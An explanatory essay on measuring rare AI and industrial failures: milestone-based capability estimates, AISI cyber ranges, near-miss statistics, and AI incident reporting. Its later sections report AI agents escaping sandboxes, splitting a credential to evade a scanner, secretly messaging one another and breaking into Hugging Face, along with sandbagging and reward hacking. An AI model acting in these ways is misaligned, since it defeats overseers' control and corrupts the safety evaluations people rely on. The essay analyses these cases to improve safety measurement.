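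Højmark and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing starting states at random from the agent's own successful runs, which requires some successes. If only two of 100 runs complete a milestone, every run at the next one starts from one of those two states, and 100 of these runs provide much less information than 100 runs from different states. If no run succeeds, the evaluator still has to write a golden solution. A related engineering method, subset simulation, creates new starting states by making small random changes to the saved ones and keeping those that still meet the milestone. This seems harder to do with an agent's half-finished project.

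### Other routes to the same result

Højmark and colleagues tested the method's accuracy on ten tasks that an agent could sometimes complete from start to finish. Most came from GAIA, a set of practical problems for AI assistants, and involved running code or solving logic and mathematics questions. They chose tasks in which each stage depends on the one before, which should suit the method. They ran the agent 100 times on each whole task and 100 times from each milestone, then checked whether the success rate on the whole task fell within the milestone method's 97.5% interval.

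The researchers graded the whole-task runs in two ways. When success required the agent to submit the right value for every milestone in the right order, the interval missed the true rate on one of the ten tasks. This is a good result, because even a perfect method has about a 22% chance of at least one miss among ten intervals of this kind. When only the final answer counted, the intervals missed the true rate on seven of the ten tasks, and the estimates were consistently too low.

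The estimates are too low because the method measures only one way of succeeding:

P(success) = P(success by the prescribed route) + P(success by any other route)

Multiplying the milestone rates estimates the agent's chance of succeeding by the prescribed route but leaves out its chance of succeeding by other routes. Suppose the prescribed route has four milestones at 10% each, but the agent could also skip them and succeed in two steps at 5% each. The prescribed route works once in 10,000 attempts and the shortcut once in 400. The agent's overall chance of success is therefore 26 times the milestone estimate.

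Tasks with parts that the agent can do in any order have the same problem. Højmark and colleagues mention crosswords and large programs with several faults, where the agent could sensibly start with any fault. They expect fixed milestones to fit worse as tasks become more complex.

In a test of dangerous capabilities, too low an estimate makes the agent look safer than it is. Running the agent more often from each milestone narrows the interval but leaves it centred on the wrong value, so the evaluator becomes more confident in that value. The bias may also grow as models improve, because a more capable agent can probably find more routes the evaluator didn't think of.

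Whole-task runs graded only by their outcome are a useful check, even if there are too few for a precise estimate. In the example with the shortcut, 400 runs would have a 65% chance of including at least one success. An evaluator who believed the figure of 1 in 10,000 would expect a success in only 4% of such sets, so a success would give them good reason to look at how the agent did it.

Phuong and colleagues also proposed a method for tasks on which an agent makes no progress even when started from a milestone. At each step, the model writes several possible continuations, the evaluator sorts them by the probability the model assigns to them, and an expert picks the first one that would help. If the expert picks the i-th continuation, the step gets a probability of 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first continuation and 1/6 for the second. The estimate for the whole task is the product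 of these probabilities. Højmark and colleagues point out that a step never gets more than 1/2, even if nearly every continuation would have worked. Ten easy steps would therefore reduce the estimate to about 1 in 1,000. In their tests, the method underestimated the success rate on every task, and its estimates had little correlation with the true rates.

### What forty failures can certify

Sometimes the agent fails every run at every milestone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this a clean sheet and ask what it implies about an agent that can keep trying after it fails. The answer depends mainly on how much progress the agent loses with each failure.

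Suppose a task has k milestones, each attempt at a milestone succeeds with probability p, and the agent has B attempts in total. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it can finish only by succeeding k times in a row. Such a streak could end on attempt k, on attempt B, or on any attempt in between, which makes B − k + 1 possible endings. Each has probability pᵏ, and the chance that at least one happens is no more than their sum. When B is much larger than k, this gives

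chance of finishing if failure erases all progress ≈ Bpᵏ

If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, it needs k successes anywhere among its B attempts, and they don't have to be consecutive. For large B, there are about Bᵏ/k! ways to choose which k attempts succeed, where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. Each choice has probability pᵏ, so

chance of finishing if the agent keeps its progress ≈ (Bp)ᵏ/k!

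The approximation for an agent that loses its progress works when Bpᵏ is small, and the one for an agent that keeps it works when Bp is small.

With four milestones, a success rate of 0.1% at each and 100 attempts, an agent has about 1 chance in 10 billion of finishing if failure erases its progress, and about 1 in 240,000, roughly 40,000 times as high, if it keeps its progress. Doubling the number of attempts doubles the risk in the first case and multiplies it by 16 in the second.

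In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied this reasoning to results published by Phuong and colleagues. Two early Gemini models had each tried a task called "Implement paper" ten times from each of four milestones, and had failed all forty runs. Phuong and colleagues put the chance of success in a single complete run below 1 in 2,700, but made no claim about repeated attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many attempts the agent could make before its overall chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, using a procedure that wrongly certifies an agent as safe at most 2.5% of the time.

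| Effect of a failure | Attempts for which the risk is at most 1% |
|---|---|
| Erases all progress, simple formula | 169 |
| Erases all progress, computer-assisted proof | 185 |
| Erases nothing | 10 |

An attempt here means one try at one milestone, so a run that passes two milestones and fails at the third uses three attempts.

The calculation starts from the highest success rates that are reasonably compatible with forty failures. If every milestone has success rate p, the probability of forty failures is (1 − p)⁴⁰, which equals 2.5% when p = 8.81%. If some milestones were easier than that, others would have to be harder, and the product of all four rates would be lower. For an agent that has B attempts and must start again after each failure, the probability of passing all four milestones is at most (B − 3) × 0.0881⁴, which stays below 1% up to 169 attempts. This formula slightly exaggerates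 the risk, because an agent that passes one milestone and then fails has used two attempts on one try. The computer-assisted proof accounts for these lost attempts and raises the limit to 185, the most that this procedure can certify from the record.

If an agent keeps its progress, the same 8.81% success rate gives it a 0.8% chance of at least four successes in ten attempts and a 1.2% chance in eleven. The forty failures can therefore certify a chance below 1% for at most ten attempts, which is fewer than the evaluators made.

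Many real agents are probably closer to keeping their progress, since files and notes usually survive a failed attempt. An agent that loses access to a system when someone notices it would be closer to starting again. Reporting only that the agent failed forty times leaves out the information that matters most for interpreting the result.

The difference is even larger for long deployments. Suppose an evaluator wants to show, at the same confidence, that an agent with a million attempts has at most 1 chance in 10,000 of completing a task with four milestones. The evaluator needs about 1,200 failed test runs if failure erases all progress, but about 16 million if the agent keeps its progress.

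An agent's progress may be saved after some milestones but not others. Suppose an agent must pass three milestones in a row before its progress is saved, then pass a fourth, and each has a 1% success rate. In 10,000 attempts, it has only about a 1% chance of ever passing the first three in a row, but it would almost certainly pass the fourth if it got that far. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that when risks are small and budgets large, the most efficient test divides its runs equally among the first three milestones and gives almost none to the fourth.

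### What the certificate takes for granted

The mathematics holds only if the agent behaves in use much as it did in testing, and the test runs don't show whether it does. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues assume that an agent in use never has a better chance of passing a milestone than it had from the prepared state, regardless of what happened earlier. An agent breaks this assumption if it learns from its failures or reaches a milestone in a better position than the prepared state. They also assume that the agent can't skip a milestone or find another route, but the results on the ten GAIA-style tasks suggest that agents often do.

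Attempts can also succeed or fail together. Suppose an agent settles on an approach at the beginning of a project. In 1 project out of 100, the approach is right and every attempt succeeds. In the rest, every attempt fails. Tests of two milestones would each show a 1% success rate. Multiplying these rates suggests a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing both milestones in two attempts, but the true chance is 1 in 100.

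The bound on success is low mainly because of the assumption about dependence between milestones. If success at one milestone could be linked to success at another in any way, forty failures would show only that a single complete run succeeds less than about 9% of the time, which is no better than the bound from forty failures at the whole task. With the assumption, the bound is about 0.006%, some 1,500 times lower.

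The evaluator must also choose the milestones and the number of runs before seeing any results. The same certificate doesn't apply if the evaluator adds milestones or stops testing because the record looks good. This matters when a developer needs a clean result to release a product.

### Counting steps on the cyber ranges

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks, and asks AI agents to take control of them. Two of the ranges have a planned sequence of steps that serve as milestones, and AISI counts how many each run completes. Every run starts at the beginning, so the average number of steps completed measures how far an agent usually gets rather than its probability of finishing.

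The larger of the two ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a company network and has 32 steps. According to *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o (August 2024) to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). None of the seven models tested completed all 32 steps, so a test that recorded only success or failure would have shown no progress over those eighteen months.

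In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first full completions of the range. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. That average isn't directly comparable with the earlier 9.8, because Mythos Preview had a budget of 100 million tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes), while the earlier models had 10 million. With the larger budget, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps.

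At the rate of growth seen with a budget of 10 million tokens, the average would have taken about another year to reach 32 steps, but the first completion came within two months. The trend pointed to a later date because an agent can finish occasionally while its average is still below 32, and because the small budget limited how many steps agents completed. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed this range with fewer than 30 million tokens.

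The averages at 100 million tokens gave a much better warning. Suppose every step is equally hard and an agent passes each with probability q. Its chance of completing at least i steps is qⁱ, so the average number of steps it completes is q + q² + … + q³², and its chance of finishing all 32 is q³². An average of 16 implies that q is about 95.3%, which gives a 22% chance of finishing. This suggests that Opus 4.6 was already close to completing the range. Its ten failures were weak evidence to the contrary, because they are compatible with a success rate as high as 26%.

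This simple model can be tested against later results. In July 2026, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly assessed Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) reported Kimi K3's results alongside those of the most capable American models.

| Model | Average steps | Chance of finishing if all steps are equally hard | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
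| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 25% | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 46% | 3 of 10 |
| Most capable American models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 80% | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

Models that completed more steps on average also completed the whole range more often, so step count tracked completion well on this range. Every completion rate is lower than the simple model implies. Any one gap could be due to chance, but together they suggest that some later steps are harder than the early ones. The best run by any model up to February 2026 completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but AISI estimated that those steps would take a human expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole range. It later raised its estimate for the whole range to 20 hours.

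The average number of steps is also steadier than the number of completions. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had finished the range in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. A difference of one success in ten is very weak evidence of which model is better. According to The Decoder, both models averaged about 22 steps, which is better evidence that they were about equally capable.

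### When the count gave little warning

AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system and has seven steps. The best models in the study that ended in February 2026 averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 steps, and no run completed more than three. An agent with that average would finish about 2% of the time if all steps were equally hard. In April, the first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete the range. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version had finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. The newer version also finished the 32-step range in 6 of 10.

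The low counts were misleading partly because a run gives no evidence about the steps after the one where it stops. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of Cooling Tower. AISI warned at the time that this didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. An agent that could do the last six of the seven steps would still average close to zero if it nearly always failed the first.

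The milestone method would have helped here, since evaluators could have started some runs beyond the obstacle. A high success rate on the remaining steps would have shown that only this obstacle kept the model from completing the whole attack. However, people have to prepare those starting states, and the results depend on how closely the states resemble the ones an agent would reach by itself.

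A step count also doesn't show why an agent stopped. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 of the 32-step range and then stalled. It may have lacked the skill for that step, or it may have been unable to stick to a long plan. Better software around the model might fix the second weakness, so how soon it could go further depends on which explanation is right.

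The token budget can hide ability in a similar way. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows with the time a task would take a person, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a small budget understates the gap between them. With 2.5 million tokens, the best recent models complete cyber tasks that would take a person about 2 hours 80% of the time. With 50 million tokens, they reach the same success rate on tasks of about 14 hours. A developer who is rewarded for low scores could get them by ending each run early.

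### A range without a planned route

The newest result comes from Zero Energy, a range that AISI built with stronger defences and no deliberate path through them, so nobody could count steps along a planned route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models took control of the network in every completed run, with their safeguards against misuse disabled. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the totals as 12 of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, which had one further run cut short by a technical fault.

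Twelve successes in twelve runs put the 95% lower bound on the success rate at 78%, so the model can almost certainly do this reliably. The result overstates the model's ability to break in from outside, because a setup mistake gave the agents more initial access than AISI intended. The range also had no security team watching for intruders.

A list of milestones can become less useful as agents improve, because evaluators can't write milestones for routes that nobody has thought of. In Zero Energy, both Astra models found routes that AISI had not placed there. According to Thesis9, AISI spent five months building the range and expected it to remain difficult for some time, but agents solved it the first time AISI used it. Pass-or-fail results gave no warning before they went from no successes with GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, to all successes with the next generation of models.

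### Agents that hold back

A model may score low because it lacks the ability or the test is badly designed, but also because it refuses the task or deliberately does it poorly. Evaluators can see open refusals, and they often test models with safeguards disabled so that refusals don't lower the score. Deliberately poor work is much harder to recognise.

A model that deliberately underperforms looks safer than it is, and the milestone method magnifies the error because it multiplies the pass rates together. Suppose a model could pass each of four milestones 20% of the time but deliberately passes each only 10% of the time. The estimated success rate for the whole task is then 1 in 10,000, when the true rate is 1 in 625.

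If a model deliberately failed every run, the test would record no successes. Increasing the runs from forty to forty thousand would tighten the certified bound without making it more accurate, because the certificate assumes that the model is no more likely to succeed in use than in testing.

An evaluator could give the model pairs of equally hard tasks that differ only in their stated purpose. A consistent gap in scores would suggest that the model deliberately underperforms on one kind of task. The comparison would miss a model that underperformed on both kinds, for example because it detected that both were tests. Scores alone can't settle the question, since a model that deliberately fails a task may get the same score as one that lacks the ability.

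GPT-6 Astra's eleven completions of Zero Energy prove that it can take control of that network. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability. According to Thesis9, AISI noted that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

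## Near-miss rates as a measure of safety

The milestone method estimates the chance of a rare success by multiplying the success rates of the stages before it. Safety engineers can treat accidents in a similar way by counting near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not:

accident rate = near-miss rate × chance that a near miss becomes an accident

Strictly, the first factor should count every dangerous event, including those that end in accidents, but leaving accidents out makes a negligible difference when they are rare.

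The relative error of a count of N independent near misses is about 1/√N, or 7% for 200 near misses. Suppose an airport has 200 near misses a year and one in 1,000 ends in a collision. The airport would average 0.2 collisions a year, with an 82% chance of none in any given year. Measuring the collision rate to within 7% from collisions alone would take about 1,000 years, because it would require about 200 collisions.

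The 7% covers only the first factor. If the figure of 1 in 1,000 could be wrong by 50%, the error in the accident rate is √(0.07² + 0.5²), which is also about 50%. Counting four times as many near misses would hardly reduce that error. The second factor has to come from accident records, a model of how accidents develop, or an assumption.

Near-miss counts from two years can be compared without knowing how dangerous near misses are, as long as that danger stays the same. A fall from 200 near misses to 150 is about 2.7 standard errors, so it probably reflects a real change. But it means fewer accidents only if the remaining near misses are no more dangerous than before. Surrogate endpoints in medicine have to meet the same kind of condition.

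### Heinrich's triangle

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that for every accident that causes a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. People usually draw this ratio as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many safety managers took the ratio to mean that preventing minor accidents would prevent deaths in the same proportion.

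Nobody can check Heinrich's original ratio, because his records have not survived. There is also little reason to expect one ratio to hold for all hazards, since touching a high-voltage line is far more likely to kill someone than slipping on a wet floor.

Suppose a factory has 190 mild near misses a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone, and 10 severe ones, each with a 1 in 100 chance. The expected number of deaths is 0.019 + 0.1, or 0.119 a year. A campaign that halves the mild near misses cuts the total number of near misses by 48% but the expected deaths by only 8%.

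Some studies have found the opposite of what the triangle predicts. Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998) found that years with fewer reported accidents in Finnish construction tended to have higher death rates. Barnett and Wang (2000) found that US airlines with more non-fatal incidents had no higher risk of passenger deaths, and if anything a lower one. Differences in reporting may explain part of both results, since a careful company may also record more of its incidents.

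Relying on minor injury rates to judge the risk of a major accident can be dangerous. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel later concluded that BP had mistaken its improving record on personal injuries, such as falls, for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions.

### Conditional damage probabilities at nuclear plants

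Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Accident Sequence Precursor programme has reviewed what went wrong at American reactors and estimated the probability that each event would have led to core damage. An event counts as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

The calculation traces how the event could have continued. Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the electricity grid, and two emergency generators start as they should. Each generator fails to start 2% of the time. If both fail, there is a 10% chance that the operators won't restore power in time to prevent core damage. The conditional probability of core damage is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 1 in 25,000.

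If one generator was out of service for repair that day, the probability is 0.02 × 0.1, or 1 in 500. Each case adds one to a simple count of near misses, but the second is 50 times as dangerous. The analyst treats equipment that failed as certain to fail and gives equipment that worked its usual chance of failing, so the event doesn't look harmless just because a generator happened to start.

In 2002, for example, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin inner lining still held back the pressure. Nobody was hurt, but the programme estimated that the plant's condition had added about 6 in 1,000 to the probability of core damage.

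Adding up such probabilities weights each near miss by its danger, which Heinrich's ratio can't do. But the weights come from a model that can be wrong. If a shared fault, such as contaminated fuel, disables both generators another 0.1% of the time, the probability in the storm example rises from 1 in 25,000 to about 1 in 7,000. The regulator's models allow for shared faults, but such faults are rare, so their probabilities are hard to estimate. More storms would help only if someone recorded why each generator failed.

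### From close calls to crashes on the road

Road researchers can measure how close a near miss came to being a crash. One measure is post-encroachment time, the gap in time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it, which is zero in a crash. Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006) used extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values, to estimate crash rates at junctions from the short gaps seen there.

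The method fits a curve to all gaps below a threshold u and extends the curve to zero. The chance that a near miss is a crash is then

(1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ describes how far the gaps typically fall below the threshold, and ξ describes how quickly the most extreme ones become rare. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−u/σ). Suppose a near miss is any gap shorter than 1.5 seconds, and σ is 0.3 seconds.

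| Value of ξ | Chance that a near miss is a crash |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 150 |
| −0.1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| −0.2 | Zero |

Small differences in the shape of the curve greatly change the estimated chance of a crash, because the crash lies beyond most of the data. With 200 near misses and a true ξ of −0.1, that estimate has a standard error of roughly a factor of four in either direction, compared with 7% for the count of near misses.

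More video would narrow that range. But the method also assumes that crashes are the extreme end of the process that produces near misses. Drivers who brake late leave short gaps and occasionally crash. A driver who has fallen asleep doesn't brake at all, so there may be hardly any near misses for crashes of that kind.

### The Washington midair collision

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. FlightGlobal reported in March 2025 that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had counted 15,214 close encounters between airplanes and helicopters there from October 2021 to December 2024. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, could have used the same data at any time.

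The number of near misses depends heavily on what counts as close. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) gives monthly averages from two tracking systems.

| Definition of a close encounter | Average per month |
|---|---|
| Within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 390 |
| Within 1,000 feet | 65.6 |
| Within 500 feet | 5.6 |

The investigators' early and later estimates conflicted, and there was no standard definition of a near miss. The identity works with any of these definitions, provided that the second factor, the chance that an encounter ends in a collision, uses the same one. Encounters within 500 feet are one-seventieth as common as those in the first row, so for the same accident rate, each must be 70 times as likely to end in a collision. One collision is far too little data to estimate either chance, because a 95%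 interval based on a single accident runs from about one-fortieth of the observed rate to 5.6 times that rate.

Even the narrowest definition gives about 67 encounters a year, enough to measure their rate to within about 12%, so noise was not the main obstacle. Gizmodo reported that 85 of the 15,214 encounters were serious and that reviewers examined such near-collisions one at a time. A reviewer looking at one case can conclude that the pilots avoided each other but miss that such cases keep happening on the same route.

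The NTSB found that the probable cause of the collision included the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway approach and its failure to regularly review such routes and the available data. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* reports that the FAA also failed to act on recommendations from local controllers and from helicopter operators who were worried about known conflict areas.

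### When a near miss looks like a success

On the night of the collision, the helicopter's instructor twice told the controller that the crew could see the jet and would keep clear of it, and the controller approved this both times. Testimony by the NTSB's chair, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), suggests that the controller expected the arrangement to work partly because it had "repeatedly worked as expected", which would have made it harder to notice that this time was different.

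Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this kind of reasoning in experiments published in 2008. They asked people to judge a space mission manager whose decisions had left a problem unexamined. Some read that the mission succeeded, some that it failed, and some that only luck had saved it. People rated the lucky manager almost as highly as the successful one and much more highly than the one whose mission failed, although all three had made the same decisions.

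In another experiment, participants controlling a simulated Mars rover decided whether to drive on despite a forecast storm. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged were more willing to drive, although everyone was told the same odds of damage. The near misses made the danger feel smaller but gave participants no reason to revise the odds.

When the odds of a wreck are unknown, surviving a storm does provide some evidence about them. Suppose the chance that a storm wrecks the rover is either 1% or 10%. One harmless storm is 0.91 times as probable under the higher figure as under the lower, so it should barely change the estimate. Ten harmless storms are 0.39 times as probable, which is stronger evidence for the lower figure. But if storms turn out to be more common than expected, the first factor in the identity has gone up, and people who look only at the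 harmless outcomes overlook this.

In later work with Matthew Cronin, Tinsley and Dillon also found that people became more cautious when an account of a near miss stressed how nearly the harm had happened. An accurate record should therefore include what prevented the accident and how likely that was to fail.

### How the count goes wrong

Most near misses enter a record only if someone reports them. Price found an average of just over 18 reported close calls a year between aeroplanes and helicopters near the Washington airport, while tracking data show almost 800 encounters a year within 1,000 feet. The Army's safety system had no record of near misses there. Few Army crews took part in voluntary reporting, and the Army didn't routinely analyse flight data from its helicopters, so it was unaware how often they flew too high. Tracking data show that 49% of helicopters on the route exceeded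 the route's altitude limits at least once.

A better reporting system can make an organisation look more dangerous. If near misses fall by 25% while the share that people report rises from 20% to 40%, the recorded number rises by half. A manager whose bonus depends on keeping that number low has an incentive to discourage reports. Price notes that some FAA staff feared retaliation for raising safety problems, and such fear also lowers the count.

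Self-driving car tests show how much a company's choice of definition can matter. In the mid-2010s, California began requiring companies that test these cars with a safety driver to report disengagements, which are occasions when the technology fails or the driver has to take over for safety. Journalists then ranked companies by miles between disengagements, although companies differed in what they counted as one.

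Apple's report for 2018 works out at about one disengagement every 1.1 miles. Partway through the year, Apple stopped reporting every disengagement and began to report only those it considered important. Under the new definition, it recorded 28 in 56,135 miles, or about one every 2,000 miles. The cars can't have become nearly 2,000 times safer within a few months, so most of the difference must come from the change in definition.

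A company can also lower its number of disengagements without changing the definition. It can test on quiet roads, where little goes wrong, or encourage its drivers to wait longer before taking over. Waiting raises the chance that a dangerous situation becomes a crash, so rewarding few disengagements can increase the accident rate.

A low count may also miss the failures that matter most. Cruise reported nine disengagements in about 863,000 miles of testing with safety drivers in 2022. In October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Such events are rare in ordinary driving, so the disengagement rate gave almost no information about how the car would respond to one.

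### Near misses in rules on AI incidents

Proposals for reporting AI incidents have borrowed from these industries. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) examine nine industries, including aviation and nuclear power, and count near misses as incidents. They suggest separate systems for learning from mistakes and punishing them, because one system can rarely do both when people won't volunteer reports that may lead to a fine. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of aviation workers.

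Laws cover near misses much less fully. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the main definitions. The European Union's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, but not of events that could have caused harm and didn't. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, covers one important kind of near miss. A developer must report a model that deceives it to escape controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition.

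Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) reviewed 24 countries in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, recommends that companies share near misses voluntarily rather than being legally required to report them. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that broad legal requirements could bury important reports among trivial ones and make companies less open with each other.

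Aviation's experience gives this argument some weight. But the forum's members have so far shared such information mainly among themselves, and a company that chooses what to share can control how high its near-miss rate appears. The tracking data from Washington were more informative than the voluntary reports because they didn't depend on anyone deciding to submit them. The closest equivalent for AI would be automatic monitoring of every run, with a rule set in advance for what counts as a near miss.

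### Registries without a count of use

Several groups collect public reports of AI failures. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest collection devoted to agents, with 487 records from 2022 to 2026. In 336 of them, a generative AI system itself took the action, and 81 of those (24%) involved real harm. This 24% may not be a good estimate of the second factor in the identity, the chance that a dangerous event becomes a harmful one.

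Kumar and colleagues explain why it would be a mistake to judge agents' safety by the share of records that involve real harm. In the full registry, 179 of 202 records of attacks and accidental failures involved real harm, compared with 5 of 285 records of researchers' demonstrations and reported vulnerabilities. If researchers publish more demonstrations, the share falls even though agents in use are no safer. Leaving out the ten largest sources raises the share from 24% to 40%.

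The first factor is also missing, because nobody knows how many times people used agents without an incident. If reports double in a year while use triples, the rate per use has fallen by a third, assuming people report the same share of failures. The registry has no data on total use or on the share of failures reported.

A registry can still show what kinds of failure occur, even without a count of how often the systems were used. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads. The registry contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, a kind that InjecAgent leaves out entirely.

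Incident counts also depend on how much each company discloses. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the independent evaluation group METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of the 24 that METR took from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's own reports on its models and three from OpenAI. Comparing companies by these numbers would penalise the one that had published the most detail. METR also warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe cases.

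Researchers can estimate part of the second factor by rebuilding incidents. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) made 108 offline reconstructions of 96 reported incidents. They paired each reconstruction with a control that was identical except that it lacked the hazard reported as the cause. In one incident, a coding agent deleted a company's live database. In the reconstruction, an agent has to fix a bug in a project whose tests wipe that database, while the control's tests use a temporary one.

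Agents built on five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% without it. These rates resemble the nuclear regulator's conditional probabilities, except that Wang and colleagues measured them instead of calculating them. If such a hazard were present in one working session in 10,000, a 25% chance of harm would mean one harmful session in 40,000.

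The reconstructions are probably more dangerous than a typical hazard, because each comes from a case that someone thought worth reporting. Nobody has measured how often such hazards occur in ordinary work. The estimates are still useful for comparing remedies. When the researchers followed each tool's output with a warning that named the hazard and its consequence, the rate of harm fell for all five models, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

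### The long-running model that OpenAI paused

OpenAI's account of its long-running model, published in July 2026, gives examples of what its tests had missed. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one kept trying. During an exercise in speeding up the training of a small language model, its users told it to post the results only to an internal chat, but the exercise's instructions asked for a public submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then made the submission.

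In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a credential to retrieve other systems' private solutions. The model split the credential into two pieces, disguised them, and rejoined them while its program ran. OpenAI notes that each step can look acceptable by itself. A test or monitor that checks actions one at a time would therefore record no near miss, however many runs it covered.

Neither event did much damage, and OpenAI treated both as warnings. It paused the model, added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions, and replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be low-severity. In one missed case, the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out before it could run. The timeout was luck, so the low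 rating is justified only if the command would have done little harm had it run.

OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the following weeks. It didn't say how many sessions took place before or after the change, so readers can't tell from this result how far the risk has fallen.

### Warnings before the summer break-ins

On 20 July 2026, the day that account appeared, OpenAI found evidence that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents had been taking a test of their ability to exploit security flaws, and the test was supposed to run in isolation. OpenAI's technical report shows that near misses came before the break-in and that staff saw some of them.

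In May, agents in training began leaving each other notes in an internal store of software packages, using it as a message board. By 26 May, some had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. Around that time, an OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents using the message board during the same kind of test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

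On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the package store. They rebuilt it and closed the routes they knew about, and testing resumed on 7 July. The next day agents were back on the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling incidents had not known that the message board existed or understood why communication between agents mattered. The company accepts that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier.

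As in Washington, people treated related warnings as separate problems. After the discovery on 5 July, OpenAI repaired the faults in the software, but the agents still had the same reasons to look for new ones. Each event was therefore better evidence about the next than one would expect from a list of repaired faults.

The near misses may also have made later ones more likely. The agents that set up a new message board on 8 July came from a model that had trained while the first board was in use. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that training sometimes rewarded agents for succeeding by unintended methods. One agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received full credit. An agent in training can be rewarded for a near miss, while a pilot who narrowly avoids a collision usually isn't. When unnoticed near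 misses are rewarded, each one raises the chance of a later failure.

A simple count of failures is also misleading when agents share information. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. If those failures were independent, their rate would have a relative error of about 4%. But they were one event with a common cause, so they provide little more information than a single failure would about how often such attacks start.

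It is harder to say how strong the warnings looked at the time. The independent investigators did not examine the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's response to them, so the account of what staff knew comes from OpenAI. It also hasn't published how many similar alerts led to nothing. If there were hundreds, the 27 June alert would have been easy to dismiss, though alerts that involved both forbidden internet access and agents working together were presumably rarer.

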